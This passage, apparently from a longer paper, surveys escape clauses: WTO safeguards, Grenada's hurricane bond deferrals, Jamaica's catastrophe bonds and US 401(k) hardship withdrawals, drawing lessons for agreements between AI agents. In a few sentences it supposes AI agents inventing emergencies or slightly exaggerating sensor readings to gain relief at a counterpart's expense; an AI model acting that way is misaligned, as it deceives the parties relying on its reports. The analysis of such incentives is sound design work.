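The first escape clause in a trade treaty is said to be the one the United States and Mexico agreed in 1943, according to *Safeguards*, an overview by Japan's trade ministry (METI). GATT adopted a similar clause in 1947 as Article XIX. A country that used it had to consult the exporting countries it hurt, and could offer them lower tariffs on other goods as compensation. If the talks failed, the exporting countries could withdraw equivalent concessions after 30 days' notice, provided they did so within 90 days of the first country's action.

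Pelc's *Seeking Escape* (2009) found that compensation for using the clause was common only in the 1950s. After that, countries had to prove instead that their hardship was severe and not self-inflicted. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, by contrast, the institution checks only that a country has paid.

*Safeguard measures*, a page on the World Trade Organization's website, reports that governments seldom used GATT's escape clause, Article XIX. Some preferred arrangements in which exporting countries agreed to limit their own sales of cars, steel or semiconductors. These deals contained a hidden payment to exporters, who could charge more for each car when they sold fewer. Compensation may therefore have declined less than the record of the escape clause suggests, because some of it had moved into private deals where nobody had to prove an injury.

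The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, banned such deals and set out what a country must prove. Imports of a product must have increased, and they must be causing or threatening serious injury to the domestic industry that makes it. Article XIX adds that the increase must result from unforeseen developments. The country's authorities must publish a detailed analysis, and they may not blame imports for injury that has other causes, including self-inflicted ones. If a steel industry is losing customers because its mills are out of date, for example, the authorities must separate that loss from the loss due to imports.

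The severity of the injury also limits the relief. A country may restrict imports only as much as needed to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust. A quota normally can't be lower than average imports over the last three representative years.

When a country passes the test, exporting countries may not retaliate during the safeguard's first three years, provided that imports have risen in absolute terms and the safeguard complies with the agreement. A safeguard can last four years, or eight with an extension, so exporting countries may retaliate against the longer ones after the third year. They may also retaliate from the start if imports have only taken a larger share of a shrinking market.

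Countries have found the test hard to pass. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted six panel reports on safeguards in the agreement's first years, and the parties appealed all of them. The country defending its safeguard lost these early cases, often because its authorities had not separated the harm done by imports from harm with other causes. Later defendants have sometimes won, as in 2021, when a panel rejected China's complaint about US safeguards on solar panels.

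The early defeats show how much harder it is to prove the cause of a hardship than to prove the hardship itself. An AI agent with a perfect record of its own losses would face the same difficulty if several things had gone wrong at once. The defeats do not show that the claims of hardship were false, because a panel reviews the analysis that a government published, and a government can argue badly for an industry that is struggling. Exporting countries also choose which safeguards to challenge, and presumably pick the weakest.

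The check also comes late. The United States imposed safeguard tariffs on steel in March 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the United States removed them the next month. Exporters received no compensation for the roughly 20 months the tariffs were in force, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. A government could therefore benefit from making a weak case. Agents that exchange digital evidence might settle a simple claim in seconds, but a dispute over causes could still last longer than the relief.

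Supporters of a price on leaving can reply that proof in trade has never been free. Investigations are slow and expensive, and the waiting period that Bagwell and Staiger analysed, usually at least two years, is a further burden. The trade record therefore cannot show whether free proof would be enough on its own.

However, the industry bears the cost of an investigation even if its claim fails, whereas a country pays compensation only if it goes ahead with a safeguard. In the model of imperfect checks, a charge on successful claims alone had to equal the whole gain from lying, while a fee on every claim could be much smaller. The move from compensation to investigation fits that result, although there is no sign that negotiators had it in mind. They may have made the move only because countries that had already cut most of their tariffs had few left to cut as compensation.

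*Does Institutional Design Matter* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2016) provides some evidence that restraints of this kind matter for trade. It examines agreements in which small groups of countries give one another better terms, using a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from features such as their sizes and the distance between them. Agreements with unconstrained escape provisions increased trade less, and adding some restrictions more than offset the difference. The result supports restraint over free exit, but it does not show whether the restraint should be a price or a demand for proof. Countries also choose which agreements to sign, so those that accept restrictions may already have been readier to trade.

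Proof is unusually likely to work between governments, because they deal with one another for decades and cannot disappear after a false claim. An exporting country that loses 20 months of steel sales will meet the United States again in the next round of talks. Two AI agents may trade only once, and a check made after the deal is over would then not deter false claims.

### A loan that pauses after a hurricane

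Some governments now borrow on terms that let them defer payments after a natural disaster. Grenada was the first to put such a clause in its bonds. *Sovereign Debt Evolution* (Ho and Fontana, 2021) reports that Hurricane Ivan caused damage worth more than 200% of the island's annual output in 2004. Grenada had to renegotiate its debts in 2005 and again in 2015, when it obtained the clause. For its lenders, therefore, the realistic alternative to an agreed pause was another default, much as the alternative to a priced exit in Rosendorff and Milner's model was the end of the agreement.

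The deferral clause in Grenada's bonds relies on CCRIF, an insurance pool for Caribbean and Central American governments. CCRIF puts measurements of a storm into a model that estimates the loss, and pays according to the estimate. If it pays Grenada for a tropical cyclone with a modelled loss above US$15 million, Grenada may defer the next half-yearly payment on its bonds. If the modelled loss is above US$30 million, it may defer the next two. Grenada must send the bondholders' trustee a certificate and CCRIF's report, but it does not have to show its accounts or the state of its roads. It may use the clause only three times.

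Hurricane Beryl struck Grenada on July 1, 2024. The IMF's *Grenada 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts the loss and damage at US$220 million, or 17% of annual output. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Use of CCRIF Payout* records that US$44 million of insurance money arrived on July 16. Because the modelled loss was above the higher threshold, Grenada was then able to defer the bond payments due in November 2024 and May 2025, and it did so. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that these payments totalled just over US$12.5 million, and that Grenada was also deferring about US$5 million on a loan from Taiwan and two smaller loans. According to the IMF, no country had previously invoked a clause allowing such a deferral.

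CCRIF was a good choice to certify the storm to the bondholders. It had to pay out US$44 million on the same storm, so it had little reason to exaggerate as a favour to Grenada. Two agents could copy this by accepting an insurer's payment, instead of the claimant's own records, as proof of an emergency. This would work only for insured risks, and only if the payment were large enough that the insurer and the claimant couldn't profit by staging a claim together.

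Grenada's notice to bondholders, printed in The New Today's *Deferral of payment due to Beryl*, shows another precaution. The government had to confirm that its hurricane cover had not shrunk since it issued the bonds, unless CCRIF had cut the cover and refused a request to keep it. Grenada cannot prevent hurricanes, but dropping its insurance could make it more vulnerable to them. Similarly, in the maintenance example, A had to prove both the emergency and its own care.

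Grenada also pays to defer. The deferred interest is added to its debt, on which it pays 7%, so deferring US$12.5 million costs about US$0.9 million a year until Grenada repays it. The bondholders receive this money as compensation for waiting, so it is not a deadweight loss. The interest would not screen out false claims by itself, because a government that could borrow elsewhere only at 10% would gain by deferring in any year, with or without a storm.

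Barbados wrote the clause into nearly all its debt in 2018 and 2019. Ho and Fontana, who advised its government, estimate that a deferral could free as much as US$700 million, almost 15% of the size of its economy. Because the sum was so large, bondholders worried about abuse. In the later version of the clause, holders of half the debt can block a deferral within 15 days of receiving notice. Creditors can use this veto to stop a false claim that satisfies the formula, but they can also use it to block a hard-hit country's legitimate claim.

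Grenada also suspended a second obligation after Beryl, under much looser terms. Its budget law requires a surplus before interest payments of at least 1.5% of annual output, but lets the government suspend this rule after a natural disaster. The suspension made no difference in 2024, because insurance money and a surge in revenue from selling citizenship to investors produced a surplus of 10%. In 2025 the government ran an estimated deficit of 3.2%. Its 2026 budget extends the suspension for another year to pay for reconstruction and other large investments.

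The IMF accepts the suspension and urges a return to the rule in 2027. Nobody doubts that the hurricane happened, but that does not show how much of a deficit two years later it caused. The bond clause avoids this argument by fixing the length of the relief in advance. An agreement between agents would need either a fixed end date for relief or fresh proof at intervals, because an agent that proved a power cut on Monday may still be claiming it on Friday.

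### A trigger that missed one hurricane and caught the next

Beryl then passed just south of Jamaica, which had bought a different kind of protection through a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond lose money if a specified disaster occurs. In 2024 the World Bank borrowed US$150 million from investors, agreeing that after a sufficiently strong hurricane it would pay some or all of the money to Jamaica instead of repaying them. Jamaica paid a yearly premium for the cover. The bond gives the World Bank an escape clause from its duty to repay investors, but a qualifying storm cancels the duty instead of suspending it.

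The proof is a calculation that Jamaica cannot influence. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a grid that divides the island and surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at the centre of a storm. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. If a storm's path crosses a box while its pressure is below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the money, and all of it for the most intense storms.

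Hurricane Beryl did not trigger Jamaica's catastrophe bond. Artemis' early analysis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, reported that the storm crossed two boxes with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, while its pressure at its closest was about 959. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, calculates that a path 15 kilometres further north, or a pressure 10 millibars lower, would have brought Jamaica at least US$45 million. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) quotes a researcher at Moody's who put the gap between the storm's pressure and the threshold at only one or two millibars, which is hard to reconcile with the thresholds that Artemis gives.

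The miss set off a dispute about whether such a trigger is fair. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, argue that rigid conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed. They put the premium at US$10.5 million a year and want the World Bank to add softer triggers, such as the declaration of a state of emergency. Jamaica had declared the whole island a disaster area after Beryl, so such a trigger might well have paid. But a government decides for itself when to declare a disaster, so investors would have to trust the party that benefits. The World Bank replied, according to Fortune, that bonds cost more if they pay out more often.

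Meenan defends the bond on different grounds. It was meant for storms with damage so severe that it occurs only about once in 42 years. Beryl cost Jamaica about US$200 million, or 1.1% of annual output, making it only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. The government's share of the cost was between US$85 million and US$200 million. It had other sources of money, including US$26.9 million from CCRIF and a US$207 million credit line that it apparently didn't use. Meenan acknowledges that 25 years is a short record for judging such rare events.

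Meenan's argument is the stronger one on Beryl, but the more general criticism still holds because air pressure is only a proxy for damage. A slow, moderate storm can cause floods and landslides without its pressure falling very low. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Moving Beryl's path by 15 kilometres would have raised the payout from nothing to US$45 million, while the damage would have changed much less abruptly.

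Such a jump does little harm when a hurricane triggers it, because nobody can move a hurricane. It would be more dangerous in a clause that relied on an agent's own sensor, since an agent just short of the threshold could gain a lot by exaggerating slightly. The parties could reduce the temptation by letting relief grow gradually from zero.

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on October 28, 2025, and this time the bond paid in full. The World Bank (2025) announced on November 7 that an outside firm had checked the storm's path and pressure against US National Hurricane Center data and found that the storm met the conditions for the full US$150 million. The money arrived on December 1, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). The table compares the three results.

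| | Grenada's bonds after Beryl | Jamaica's bond after Beryl | Jamaica's bond after Melissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Insurer's modelled loss | Storm's path and pressure | Storm's path and pressure |
| Main threshold | US$30 million for two deferrals | 950 and 940 millibars in the boxes crossed | Level for a full payout |
| Relief | About US$12.5 million deferred | None | US$150 million |
| From landfall to relief | 134 days, when the first payment fell due | – | 34 days |

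CCRIF paid sooner than either instrument. It sent Jamaica the first US$8 million of a total US$91.9 million on November 3, six days after Hurricane Melissa. IFR (2025) reported that Jamaica had to keep paying its international bondholders because those bonds had no clause like Grenada's.

*Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) describes the bargain as a fast payment under fixed rules in exchange for basis risk. Jamaica renewed it in May 2026, when the World Bank arranged a new bond with US$200 million of cover (World Bank, 2026). At the investors' margin of 6.75% a year, this costs about US$13.5 million annually, or 2.7 times the modelled average annual payout. Jamaica owes that premium for the right to relief whether or not a storm comes, so only the trigger, and not the premium, discourages false claims.

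The new bond also has a higher modelled chance of at least some payout, 3.86% a year compared with 2.34% for the previous bond. Its margin is still slightly lower than the previous bond's 7%. This does not refute the World Bank's point about cost, because market conditions have changed and a different firm modelled the risk.

Jamaica's wider arrangements combine proof with a price to deal with basis risk, as the running example did for emergencies that A could not prove. Jamaica receives money it does not have to repay when a storm meets the formula, and it can borrow when the formula pays too little. It apparently did not draw on its credit line after Beryl, but it asked for access to another, of up to US$84 million, after Melissa. Having to repay the money seems to have discouraged borrowing after the milder storm, although two storms are very little evidence.

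Hurricanes are close to the easiest emergencies to prove, because everybody can see them and a public agency with no stake in the contract measures them. These cases are much weaker evidence about whether AI agents could prove private breakdowns. Neither clause has faced a serious attempt at abuse, because Beryl and Melissa were plainly real.

### Retirement savings: a tax and a hardship rule

Weather records can't confirm most personal hardships. US retirement law handles these hardships with separate rules for withdrawing money and for taxing it. Savers in a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account, get tax relief on money they are supposed to leave there until age 59½. While they still work for the employer, many can withdraw money earlier only by showing an "immediate and heavy financial need", such as medical bills, funeral costs or rent to avoid eviction, and they may take no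 more than they need.

A saver who meets that test can withdraw money early, but hardship alone does not exempt the withdrawal from a 10% tax on top of ordinary income tax. Someone who takes out $10,000 to stop an eviction still owes an extra $1,000. The tax has separate exceptions, including disability and medical bills above 7.5% of income. The law therefore requires both proof and payment for most hardships, but only proof for a few.

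The 10% penalty on early withdrawals goes to the US Treasury, so it is a transfer rather than a deadweight loss. It doesn't compensate the person harmed by the withdrawal, who is the same saver in old age. Amador and colleagues' model of a tempted saver fits this case better than any two-party model.

Since 2023, employers have been able to accept a saver's own written statement that the need is real, that the amount is no larger than necessary and that no other money is available. They don't have to see a hospital bill or eviction notice first. This relaxes the rule on access but does not change the tax. A saver must still claim any exemption from the tax on a tax return, which the authorities may audit, and false statements carry penalties.

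Hardship withdrawals have become more common since then, but the rise had already begun. Vanguard, which administers accounts for nearly 5 million savers, reported that 2.1% of them made a hardship withdrawal in 2021, 2.8% in 2022, 3.6% in 2023 and 4.8% in 2024. The increase in 2022, before the new rule, was almost as large as the increase in 2023.

Several other changes could explain the trend. Prices rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, which strained household budgets. More employers were enrolling workers automatically, which brought in low-paid people with no other savings. An earlier law had also loosened restrictions that had worked partly as a price on withdrawals. Until 2019, savers generally had to borrow from the account first if they could, and after a withdrawal they had to stop contributing for six months, which could also lose them their employer's contributions.

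Even if self-certification caused some of the growth, savers were not necessarily lying. Some people with real emergencies may previously have given up because they couldn't find the right documents or wait for approval. In the earlier models' terms, more withdrawals could mean a higher false acceptance rate or a lower false rejection rate. A better test would compare employers that adopted self-certification with similar ones that did not, and check a random sample of the claims against bills and bank records.

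Congress's newest exception, which took effect in 2024, requires neither proof nor tax on small withdrawals. If the employer's plan allows it, a saver may withdraw up to $1,000 in a year for an emergency with only a written statement. The saver cannot make another such withdrawal for three years without first repaying the money or contributing the same amount. This limits reuse, as the rule on trade safeguards does. It works much better for a saver, who keeps the same tax number for life, than for an agent that could return under a new name.

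The pension rules are the closest parallel to an agent that cannot prove its emergency, because they rely on a person's word, backed by a tax and the chance of an audit. But savers also have a reason to be honest apart from the rules, since a saver who invents an emergency spends his own retirement money. When an agent invents one, its counterpart bears the loss. A penalty that is enough for savers may therefore be far too small for agents, even if agents respond to it as reliably as people do.
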